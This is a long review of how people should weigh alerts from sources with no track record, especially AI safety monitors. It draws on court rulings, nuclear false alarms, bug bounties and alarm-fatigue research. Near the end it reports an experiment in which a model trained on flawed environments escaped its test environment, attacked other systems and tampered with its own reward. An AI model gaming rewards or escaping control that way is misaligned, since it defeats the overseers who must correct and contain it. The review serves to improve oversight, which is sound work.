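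People also find independence hard to use. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch gave 465 people a case about a warehouse fire in which one investigator had reported arson. Participants could then choose to hear from a colleague who had read that report or from one who hadn't, and most preferred the one who hadn't. Yet their belief in arson rose no more when the colleague who hadn't read the report agreed with it than when the one who had read it agreed.

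Participants saw both reports and had to imagine having seen only one, which may explain part of this. But the finding suggests that labelling two monitors "independent" won't be enough to make readers weigh their agreement properly, and that someone may have to do the multiplication for them.

### When to look and when to act

A recipient can have good reason to check a report without believing it. Suppose a check costs $1 and missing a real incident costs $1,000. If the check would reveal the incident in time to prevent the whole loss, it is worth making whenever the probability of an incident is above 0.1%. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

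In the example with a base rate of 1%, every record is above the threshold before any monitor flags it, so a flag mainly helps reviewers decide what to read first. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a report needs a likelihood ratio of about 100 to justify a check. A single flag from the untested monitor, which has a ratio of 11, raises the probability to only 0.011%. Flags from two independent monitors raise it to 0.12%, which is just enough.

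Estimates of the burden of checking a report should also account for the queue. A ten-minute check may be a small burden when the queue is empty, but when the queue is full it displaces another check that might have found something worse.

Stronger responses need more evidence because they do more harm if the report is wrong. If a response prevents the whole loss, it is worth taking when the probability of an incident is above:

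cost of responding to a false report / (that cost + loss prevented)

The table applies this formula to some invented costs, with a loss of 1,000 in each case.

| Response | Cost if the report is false | Justified above |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 1 | 0.1% |
| Pause the agent for an hour | 20 | 2% |
| Cut off a customer's service | 1,000 | 50% |

One flag from the untested monitor gives a probability of 10%, which justifies reading the log and pausing the agent but is far too low to justify cutting off the customer. A second, independent flag raises the probability to 55%, just above the threshold for cutting off the customer. Reading the log would usually be a better next step than acting on 55%, since it takes little effort and might settle the question.

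Checking a new monitor's flags is also worth more than this calculation suggests, because each check adds to the monitor's record. If reviewers have confirmed three flags out of three, the next check moves the 80% estimate up to 83% or down to 67%. If they have confirmed 450 out of 500, the next check moves the estimate by at most 0.2 percentage points. A monitor can't build a record if the company ignores its flags for lack of one, so it makes sense to check some early flags even when the probability of an incident is below the threshold.

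## How have courts, warning centres and security teams treated unproven reporters?

Judges, missile-warning officers and software maintainers often have to act on reports from sources with no track record. They have looked for other evidence of reliability, such as a prediction that police can check or a reading from a second sensor that works differently from the first.

### Two questions about an informant

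American police usually need "probable cause" to search a home, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime there. They often rely on an informant whom the judge issuing the warrant never meets. In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), the US Supreme Court required police to tell the judge some of the circumstances behind the informant's claim and some of their reasons for thinking the informant credible or the information reliable. The officers in that case had sworn only that a credible person had given them reliable information about heroin in a house.

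In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court applied the same two requirements to a tip that a man was running an illegal betting business. It found that the FBI had given no reason for calling the informant reliable, and that the tip had too little detail to rule out casual rumour. The FBI had confirmed parts of the story, but those parts didn't suggest a crime.

These requirements correspond roughly to basis and track record. OpenAI's alerts to outside developers would meet neither. The developer can at least look up the flagged request, while the judge in Aguilar had only the sentence the officers wrote.

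Under a strict version of the test, a source with no track record may fail the second requirement, no matter how well it explains what it saw.

### A letter that made predictions

In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Sue and Lance Gates of selling drugs. According to the letter, Sue would drive their car to Florida on 3 May, leave it to be loaded with drugs and fly home, and Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight to Florida for 5 May. Federal agents watched him arrive, go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates, and head north by car the next morning with a woman. A judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

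The Illinois courts excluded the evidence because the letter failed both parts of the test. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the US Supreme Court agreed that the letter was not enough by itself but abandoned the test. Judges now weigh all the circumstances together, and strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. An informant with an unusually good record need not fully explain a particular tip, and a detailed first-hand account can carry weight even if the police doubt the informant's motives. A bare conclusion like the one in *Aguilar* is still not enough.

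The letter's predictions took the place of a track record. A trip to Florida is innocent, but someone inventing a story would be unlikely to guess that Lance Gates would fly there and start driving back the next morning. The letter also contained a mistake, since Sue rode home in the car instead of flying. A correct prediction can be good evidence even if the source gets a related detail wrong.

The Court's main practical argument was that anonymous tips often help solve crimes but could seldom pass the old test. Justice Brennan, in dissent, wanted to keep the old requirements so that no judge could approve a search without some assurance that an honest or credible person had obtained the information reliably. The new approach is closer to Bayes' rule, which also lets strong evidence on one point offset weak evidence on another. But it gives a recipient who already wants to act more freedom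 to excuse gaps in the evidence.

### Two anonymous calls

Police need only "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than probable cause, to stop someone briefly. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous call did not provide reasonable suspicion. The caller said that a young black male in a plaid shirt at a particular Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers frisked a 15-year-old who matched the description and found a gun.

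The US Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The accurate description helped police find the person the caller meant, but anyone at the bus stop could have given it, and it didn't show that the caller knew about a hidden gun. The caller also made no predictions that the police could test. Finding the gun made no difference, because the Court judged the officers by what they knew before the search.

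A monitor's report can have the same weakness. In the earlier example of the backup agent, the firewall's log confirmed the upload but not the theft. The Court refused to use hindsight, but a company should use it when assessing a monitor's track record. It should count a flag that was right by luck as correct, even though that luck doesn't justify a reckless response.

The other call succeeded. In 2008 a woman called 911 in California to report that a silver Ford pickup had run her off the road, and she gave its licence plate. Police found the truck about 18 minutes later and 19 miles south. They followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, then stopped it and found 30 pounds of marijuana.

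In the US Supreme Court's *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014), five of the nine justices upheld the stop and gave three reasons to trust the caller:

- she claimed to have seen the event herself
- she reported it soon afterwards, which left little time to invent a story
- 911 calls can be traced, so a false caller risks punishment

Few items on this list are reasons to trust an AI monitor. It reads the transcript directly, which is a real advantage. But speed is no sign of honesty, because a language model can produce a false account as quickly as a true one, and the threat of punishment doesn't apply to a monitor.

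Justice Scalia's dissent made two objections that apply well beyond traffic stops. The first was about the base rate. The police had stopped the truck on suspicion of drunk driving, but the caller had never said that the driver was drunk. Scalia guessed that drunk drivers commit about 0.1% of traffic violations, and wrote that the figure would have to be at least 5% to justify the stop. An accurate report of bad driving is therefore weak evidence of drunkenness unless drunkenness is a common cause of bad driving. The second objection was that the officers had looked for further signs of drunkenness for five minutes and found none. The majority replied that a drunk driver may drive more carefully near a police car. That may be true, but five minutes of good driving should still have made drunkenness somewhat less likely.

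The caller had apparently given her name, but neither she nor the dispatcher who took the call came to the hearing, so prosecutors did not introduce the recording and treated the tip as anonymous. The US intelligence agencies' rules on source descriptors are meant to prevent losing information about a source in this way.

### Why the Court preferred a drug dog's training record

The closest legal parallel to an AI monitor is a drug-detection dog. In 2006 a German shepherd called Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the door of Clayton Harris's truck, and a Florida officer searched it. The officer found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. While Harris was out on bail, Aldo signalled at the same truck again, and a second search found nothing of interest.

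The Florida Supreme Court ruled that the first search lacked probable cause. It required prosecutors to produce records of the performance of the dog, Aldo, in the field, including how often he had signalled when no drugs were found. His handler had recorded only the signals that led to arrests, which would make almost any dog look accurate.

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It pointed out that always requiring field records would rule out any dog on its first day at work. It also argued that field records can miss a dog's failures and make correct alerts look like errors. If a dog fails to react to a car with drugs in it, nobody searches the car or learns of the miss. If the dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be well hidden, or the dog may have smelled drugs that are no longer there. In a controlled test, by contrast,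 the examiner knows where the drugs are. Aldo's handler hid drugs in some vehicles and buildings and left others empty, and the training logs showed that Aldo always found the drugs.

The Court therefore accepted test results in place of a track record. If a genuine organisation has certified the dog after controlled testing, or the dog has recently completed a suitable training programme, a judge can presume that its signal gives probable cause. The defendant can challenge the quality of the tests, the dog's results in them, or the circumstances of the particular signal.

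The argument about misses applies directly to monitors, and seeded tests address it in the same way that tests with hidden drugs do for dogs. The argument about false alarms is weaker for monitors, because a reviewer can often read the whole transcript and confirm that a flag was wrong, whereas an officer can't check whether a smell was present.

Controlled tests also have weaknesses that the Court didn't resolve. A handler who knows where the drugs are may give the dog cues without meaning to. A company makes a similar mistake if the people who write a monitor's instructions can see the test cases. Testing may also cover too few environments. Harris's lawyers raised this problem and the shortage of blind tests, in which the handler doesn't know where the drugs are, but too late for the Court to consider either.

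By preferring tests, the Court also leaves out the base rate, which is the share of cars that contain drugs. Suppose a dog signals at 95% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without. In a training yard where half the cars contain drugs, 95% of its signals are right. On a road where one car in 100 contains drugs, only 16% of its signals are right. Field records can reveal this drop but training logs can't, even if residual smells in the field make the dog look somewhat worse than it is.

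The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had asked for more than a local training log. Its *"Sniff up to snuff," says Supreme Court in Drug-detecting Dog Case* (2013) describes its argument that police should base their investigative techniques on research, testing and data, and its case page also calls for national standards. The Court relied partly on the police's own interest in accurate dogs, which save them wasted searches. Police do have that incentive, but an officer who already wants to search a car may also welcome a dog that signals easily.

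### Machine evidence at trial

Tips and dogs help police decide whether to investigate, but evidence at a trial has to meet stricter rules. US federal courts don't yet have a rule written for AI evidence. Under Rule 702, an expert witness must show that the methods behind an opinion are reliable. A technician who runs a program and prints its answer may not be an expert, so the program's conclusion could reach a jury without passing that test. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Jeffrey Bellin, the law professor whose article the post summarises, says no rule directly prevents this.

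The proposed Rule 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to such evidence. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Lawyers for plaintiffs complained that the rule's original term, "machine-generated evidence", might cover location data and surveillance footage that courts already accept. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts they would need.

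In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, decided not to advance the proposal for now. It revised the text to cover only artificial intelligence and planned to consult technical experts. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

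The draft's explanatory note asks more of those tests than the Supreme Court asked of Aldo's. A judge would consider:

- whether someone had validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case
- whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated it
- what records the system keeps and deletes
- whether others could reproduce or audit the output

If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, though strong validation studies might justify admitting it. A monitor tested only by its own developer, on short invented transcripts, would do badly on this list.

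The proposal's future is uncertain. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said that no version could take effect for more than three years. Experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI project.

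Bellin would instead treat AI statements as hearsay, the category for what a witness heard from somebody else. Courts generally exclude hearsay but make many exceptions for more trustworthy kinds. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules doubts that this approach suits AI, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

### The computer that was presumed to be right

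Courts in England and Wales take the opposite approach, presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The presumption goes back to a 1997 recommendation by the Law Commission, a law reform body, according to *The Post Office Horizon IT scandal* (2020). It has applied since 2000, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025). In NATO's terms, the presumption gives a new computer system close to an A for reliability when it should get an F.

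The Post Office's Horizon accounting system reported shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran them for theft and false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions linked to Horizon's faults.

Stephen Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that a defendant has to meet only a low threshold to defeat the presumption, after which the side relying on the computer must prove that the computer is reliable. In practice, the challenge is often insurmountable, particularly when a large institution runs the system, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022). The institution has the error logs and the engineers, while the defendant may not know which fault to ask about. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, calls the defendant's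 burden unmanageable and argues for moving it to the side relying on the computer.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began collecting evidence on whether to change the presumption. EWI, a body for expert witnesses, reports that any reform would cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device only records. The presumption would then probably still apply to a firewall's log of an upload, but would no longer apply to a monitor's conclusion that the upload was theft. It was still in place in March 2026, when Lord Beamish called it an "absurdity" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

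### False warnings of nuclear attack

Officers at missile-warning centres have minutes to assess a warning, while courts can take months to weigh a source. The officers' systems have no record of detecting a nuclear missile attack because no country has ever launched one. American and Soviet systems gave several false warnings between 1979 and 1983.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | What contradicted it |
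|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, US | A large Soviet attack | Data from an attack exercise entered the live warning system | The satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 and 6 June 1980, US | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty chip in a communications device | The satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected from high clouds into a satellite's sensors | No missiles appeared on ground radar |

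The American centres relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself when it comes into range. Sunlight on clouds might fool a heat sensor but wouldn't produce an echo on a distant radar, so the two provide independent corroboration when they agree.

In 1979 and 1980, however, the sensors worked correctly, and the errors arose in the computers and communications systems that carried their data. Officers discovered this by checking with the sensor sites. Someone who compared only the warning displays in different command centres might have mistaken copies of one error for independent agreement. Similarly, a dashboard, an email and a weekly summary can all repeat one monitor's flag.

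The 1979 alarm also shows why a company that plants invented incidents in live traffic as tests needs a reliable way to identify them before anyone responds as if they were real. After that alarm, the US military moved its testing to a separate site. The 1980 fault was partly due to message design. The communications device constantly sent test messages formatted like real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

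The Soviet alarm depended much more on one person's judgment. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported one launch, then four more. The system had been in service for only about a year, and it gave its own alert the highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

In later interviews, Petrov said that the system was new and that he didn't yet trust it. He also thought that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the alert, but it could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, so he had to decide before that check was complete. He later put his odds of being right at no better than even.

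Petrov treated the system as unproven because it had a short record, regardless of the reliability rating it reported, and he considered how plausible its warning was. Both reasons were sensible, but neither could distinguish a false alarm from a small real attack. An officer who always dismissed a new system's surprising reports would be right nearly every time but would miss the event the system was built to detect. The American officers used a better method in 1979 and 1980, because their check could have either supported or contradicted the warning.

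Precautions made it easier to wait for more evidence. During the American alarms, bomber crews went to their aircraft and started their engines, but they could easily stand down once the sensor sites reported that nothing was coming.

### Newcomers in bug bounty programmes

Software companies regularly hear from unproven reporters through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. On HackerOne, a large platform for these programmes, a researcher earns 7 points for a report that leads to a fix, loses 5 for one that doesn't apply, and loses 10 for spam. The researcher's average score per report is called their Signal. A company can set a minimum Signal, and people who don't meet it, including newcomers, can submit only a few trial reports.

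Trial reports limit how much time a newcomer can waste while letting them build a record. A company could treat a new monitor similarly by guaranteeing that someone will check its first few flags each week, and raising that number as reviewers confirm its flags. Urgent flags would need an exception, because an attack could do harm before the next week's checks.

Automated systems can build records on these platforms too. In 2025 XBOW, an automated system for finding security flaws, reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. Its makers said it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted about 300 other reports, while more than 200 were duplicates and a similar number were only informative. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission, so the record reflects their work as well as the system's. A leaderboard also rewards volume, so it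 is a weaker measure of precision than an average such as Signal.

### AI-written reports to curl and Linux

The best public account of AI-written reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, an open-source program that transfers data in a vast number of devices. He wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning plausible machine-written text that describes no real flaw. About 5% of all submissions described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

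The reports took a long time to dismiss because they looked competent. They cited functions and described attacks in the right vocabulary, but the functions sometimes didn't exist. Three or four people each spent half an hour or more on every report. At 5% precision, that is at least 30 person-hours per real vulnerability (20 reports × 3 people × half an hour). The project depends heavily on volunteers.

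Good AI-assisted reports began to arrive in the same year. In September 2025 Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent curl a long list of possible defects he had found with AI tools. The list led to about 50 fixes, mostly for minor bugs. Rogers had sorted the tools' output before sending it, which many of the people who submitted slop apparently hadn't done. Whether someone had checked a report was therefore a much better guide to its quality than whether it used AI.

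curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send rubbish. By spring the problem had changed, and Stenberg described a flood of security reports in which many were really good. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, gave a similar account. Two years earlier, the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week. It was now getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. Different people also began to report the same bug, which had rarely happened before, probably because they were using similar tools. A maintainer should not count such reports as fully independent.

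Reports from even the strongest models still needed checking. In May 2026 Stenberg described a scan of curl by Claude Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team upheld one, of low severity. Five findings are too few to estimate the model's precision, since one out of five is consistent with anything from about 1% to 72%. But they do show that a reporter's own "confirmed" label is weak evidence that a vulnerability is real.

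For security teams, a reproducible demonstration takes the place of a track record. If a report includes a short program that makes curl crash, a maintainer can run it without knowing anything about the person or model that wrote it. A crash doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the bug, so the maintainer has to judge that separately. An AI monitor can seldom demonstrate an agent's intent this way, though it can point to what the agent did, such as a tool call that sent data.

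Distrust of AI-written reports was reasonable in mid-2025, when most of them were worthless. But a maintainer who began filtering them out then and never stopped would have discarded reports of real vulnerabilities less than a year later.

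## How do people respond to reliability grades and machine alerts?

A grade or a precision figure helps only if the person reading it responds sensibly. In experiments, intelligence officers interpreted the same grade very differently, and people who heard many false alarms ignored some of the true ones.

### What a grade means to the officer reading it

Evaluators using the NATO scale are supposed to choose a letter for the source and a number for the claim independently. They rarely seemed to do so in a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching pair such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were graded B2, so the grades would do little to help a reader choose between most of them.

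*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) gives these figures and describes a follow-up with officers on an intelligence course. The officers' source grades differed from the course's official answers about 15% of the time, and their claim grades about half the time. A flow diagram of simple questions didn't improve the grades.

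B2 may be popular because it is safe for the evaluator. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, call it an "accountability sweet spot" because it lets evaluators present information as valuable without sounding overconfident or uncritical. They argue that such grading methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity", and would replace them with flexible guidelines suited to the context.

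Samet's own experiment tested how 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course read the grades. They did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they saw a single grade on a report that their camp would be attacked the next day, and estimated the probability of an attack.

| Source grade | Average estimate | Claim grade | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 86% | 1, confirmed by other sources | 93% |
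| B, usually reliable | 73% | 2, probably true | 79% |
| C, fairly reliable | 57% | 3, possibly true | 61% |
| D, not usually reliable | 36% | 4, doubtful | 38% |
| E, unreliable | 18% | 5, improbable | 21% |

The averages are neatly spaced, but the captains disagreed widely. Their estimates for "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" each ranged from 40% to 80%. They agreed much more about order. When they estimated probabilities for combined grades, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89. A reader can therefore use the grades to tell which of two reports is better, but not whether either is good enough to act on. If a response is justified above 50%, one captain would act on a C and another wouldn't, even if they agreed about the evidence.

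When the captains saw both grades, a drop of one number in the claim's grade lowered their estimates about as much as a drop of two letters in the source's grade. In about three-quarters of the comparisons between conflicting reports, they preferred the one with the better claim grade, such as a C1 over an A3.

Most of them also expected the two grades to match. In another task, the captains were told that a computer fault had deleted one grade, and they estimated it from the other. Ten treated the grades as independent and 27 as linked. Those 27 thought a claim from an F source was more than twice as likely to have a 5 (21%) as a 1 (9%). An F means that nobody can judge the source yet, but they expected bad information from it. If a company gives every new monitor an F, some staff will probably read it as close to an E.

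Samet considers the link reasonable, because someone who knows nothing else about a report can only judge it by its source. The paper recommends replacing the pair of grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on all the available evidence. Intelligence staff would still keep a record for each source, and perhaps separate records for different kinds of information. Separate records would suit AI monitors, whose error rates vary greatly between kinds of incident.

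The number would have to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the reports rated at 70% were true. Samet expected this to be hard for human evaluators. Calibration should be easier for a monitor, since the operator can compare thousands of its scores with known answers and correct the scores.

### Trusting a report and believing it

The source's grade can also matter more than the claim's, depending on the question. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 people from the general public. Participants saw only pairs of grades, with no report attached, and rated the information from 0 to 100 on accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use it.

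Grades are hardest to judge when the source's reliability conflicts with the claim's credibility. An A5 is an improbable claim from a completely reliable source, and an E1 is a completely credible claim from an unreliable one. The analysts rated the A5 information as more trustworthy but the E1 information as more likely to be accurate. In two milder conflicts, A3 against C1 and C5 against E3, they also trusted the information from the more reliable source more, but their accuracy ratings showed no clear difference. Members of the general public trusted the information from the more reliable source more in two of the three comparisons, and rated neither grade as more likely to be accurate.

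The wording of a question can therefore change which report people prefer. A reviewer who is asked "Do you trust this flag?" will probably think about the monitor's reputation. Asking "How likely is it that this happened?" is more useful and should draw more attention to the claim. Accuracy was also the only rating that consistently predicted whether participants would use the information.

Kelly and colleagues asked for most of the ratings twice to check whether sharp conflicts between the grades make people less consistent, as a smaller 2023 study by Mandel and colleagues had suggested. The analysts' two answers were closest for moderate mismatches such as A3, further apart for sharp conflicts such as A5, and furthest apart for perfect matches such as A1. The general public were also more consistent with moderate mismatches than with sharp conflicts, though the effect was small.

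The result that reports graded A1 are the hardest to judge is odd, and it depends partly on how researchers score consistency. The 2023 scoring rule tended to assign less error to answers near 0 or 100, which matching grades often produce. The 2025 rule mildly penalises those answers. When Kelly and colleagues applied the new rule to the 2023 data, the advantage of matching grades disappeared. They then compared grades that should all produce answers near the middle of the scale. People judged C3 more consistently than E1, but not clearly more consistently than A5. The effect of sharply conflicting grades on consistency is still unsettled.

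### Words and numbers

Samet's results favour numbers over verbal grades, at least for communication between people who don't work together. Better verbal scales would also help. Some have been built from research on how readers interpret each term, and in tests on climate science and intelligence analysis, people understood these better than the scales used by the UN's climate panel and by American and British intelligence.

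A monitor's operator can count how many flags were confirmed, so it has less need to describe reliability in words. "Reviewers confirmed 45 of 50 flags" leaves much less room for interpretation than "usually reliable", and it also shows how small the sample is. However, people may treat a number as more certain than it is.

A grade from a single human reviewer may not be reliable. Trained raters who scored intelligence products against official standards agreed poorly as individuals, but the average scores of groups of three or more were reliable. A company could use three reviewers for its most serious flags, though few could afford to do so for every flag.

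### Ignoring alarms in proportion

People tend to respond less to an alarm after it has often been false, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at a rate close to the share that were true, which psychologists call probability matching.

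Reviewers who match miss many real flags, even though matching may feel like a fair compromise. The table shows what would happen to 100 flags if reviewers opened a share equal to the monitor's precision and could not tell which flags were real before opening them.

| Monitor's precision | Real incidents | Flags opened | Real incidents found | Real incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 75 | about 56 | 25% |
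| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 25% | 25 | 25 | about 6 | 75% |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | probably none | 95% |

If all the flags look equally likely to be real and one is worth opening, then all of them are worth opening. A reviewer who doesn't have time for that should skip the least likely or least harmful ones, not a random share.

The students had to respond to each alarm while doing another task, so taking every alarm seriously would have distracted them from it. In four later laboratory experiments with 256 participants, people who couldn't check the alarms ignored many of them when half or fewer were true. When people could check each alarm against other data, the cry-wolf effect was much smaller, regardless of how much effort the check took. Their responses still depended on whether they had other tasks at the same time.

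People who review an AI monitor's alerts can usually open the transcript, so false alarms should be less likely to make them ignore later alerts than if they heard only a siren. OpenAI employees who receive a signal from a zero-retention customer are worse off because they can't see the conversation. The Anthropic researchers who read roughly 50 agent runs a week can see the evidence, but it could help them less if the queue grew.

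### Overlooking the real one

A reviewer who opens a flag may still fail to recognise a real incident. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer whose last 200 flags were all harmless may read the next one expecting another false alarm.

Telling people they are doing badly can make them more alert but may not make them better judges. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), participants got good feedback, bad feedback or none, regardless of their actual performance. Those who got bad feedback raised more false alarms than either other group, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not measurably differ. They had become readier to say "yes", which also catches more targets. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment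 could have missed a modest change in sensitivity.

Pressure on reviewers could work the same way. After an embarrassing miss, a manager might tell staff to be more careful and then see confirmed incidents rise, but some of the additional ones may be harmless. To find out whether the reviewers have improved, the company would have to test them on known incidents and known false alarms and measure how often they misjudge each.

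### Weighing false alarms against misses

False alarms make people slower to act when an alarm sounds, while misses, once people discover them, make people less willing to relax when the system is silent. Reviewers can therefore stop paying attention to a monitor that raises many false alarms, even if it never misses anything.

Someone still has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026), a laboratory study of how much people value warnings of different quality, finds no existing guidance on that choice beyond the assumption that people weigh the two errors equally. That assumption fits AI incidents poorly, because a miss might let an agent steal data, while a false alarm might take ten minutes to dismiss.

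*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a worked example, though its reviewers were language models checking other models' work. Giving these AI overseers a detailed trace of the procedure behind each answer cut their miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Suppose they check 1,000 answers, half of them flawed, and both errors cost the same:

- without the trace, 7 misses and 195 false alarms cost 202 units
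- with the trace, no misses and 300 false alarms cost 300 units

The trace prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Many companies would accept that ratio for a serious incident. But if only 1% of the answers were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, the trace would prevent 0.14 misses and add about 208 false alarms. A miss would then have to do nearly 1,500 times as much harm as a false alarm.

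Labeling each piece of evidence with the option it described was an easier improvement, and it cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. People might benefit from similar labels. A reviewer who gets 40 pages of log entries has to work out which entries support the claim of theft and which only show that an upload happened.

### When the monitor is usually right

A very precise monitor creates the opposite problem. If 98 of its 100 flags are real, a reviewer who upholds all of them without reading will be right 98% of the time. This reviewer would look excellent in the company's statistics, and only the people affected by the two false flags would have reason to complain. Planting a few known false flags in the queue would reveal the habit, just as planting incidents reveals what a monitor misses.

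People can also rely too much on the absence of an alert. An employee who believes that the monitor catches everything may not bother to report a strange deletion, so incidents that a good monitor misses can go unnoticed.

Researchers have less direct evidence about how people review AI flags than about how they respond to older kinds of alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) studies how to present a model's confidence to security analysts. It relies on simulation and outlines a future trial with 15 practitioners and 25 people from university courses in cybersecurity and related subjects.

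One experiment used a simulated subway X-ray task. Participants received a plain alarm, an alarm with a stated likelihood, or a decision from the machine, and the machine was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Their ability to distinguish threats from harmless bags depended on the combination of format and reliability, and no format was clearly best overall. The analysis included only six people at each level of reliability, so it is weak evidence for any particular design, but it gives a reason not to assume that a display that suits an unreliable monitor will also suit a reliable one.

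### The flags Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its reviewers had rejected some correct flags from automated monitors. The company trains its models partly on practice tasks, called environments, that score the model's work automatically. A faulty environment may reward cheating or be impossible to complete without it. The monitors flag suspected faults, and a person decides whether each flag is right.

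By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and loopholes, and put them back only after fixing them. But reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false positives, so these stayed in training longer than they should have.

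Wrongly dismissing a flag is especially harmful here because a model can keep learning from the faulty environment. To see how bad the effect could be, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the experiment concentrated many faults in one training run, it shows the danger of leaving faults in place but not the harm from dismissing a single flag.

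Anthropic doesn't report how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed or how many false ones they had to read, so attributing the dismissals to a cry-wolf effect would be a guess. The rarity of faults is unlikely to fully explain them, because faults affected more than one environment in ten. The backlog may have contributed, since a tired reviewer has an incentive to find a flag false when dismissing it closes the case and upholding it creates repair work.

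Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. That should keep more faulty environments out of training, but a stricter rule could also act like the bad feedback in the low-prevalence experiment and make reviewers uphold more flags, both valid and false. The rule will work better if it makes reviewers look for specific evidence, such as a test showing that a suspected loophole doesn't work. Anthropic also expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its systems more precise, which would leave reviewers fewer false flags to reject.

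To measure how often reviewers dismiss correct flags, a second person could reread a random sample of the dismissals.

### Should reviewers know the monitor's precision?

Reviewers will form an impression of a monitor's precision even if the company doesn't give them a measured figure. That impression may come from a bad week or from a version the company has since replaced, so a measured figure is a better starting point.

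A reviewer who learns that only 5% of flags are real may open only 5% of them. A laboratory game about forecasts suggests how to reduce that risk. Players decided whether to pay to avoid a possible loss. Forecasts that gave probabilities were better at persuading them to take a precaution they would otherwise have skipped, while plain recommendations were better at persuading them to carry on as usual. Plain warnings suffered more from the cry-wolf effect, because they conveyed false certainty and lost credibility when nothing happened. Combining a probability with a recommendation captured most of the benefits of both.

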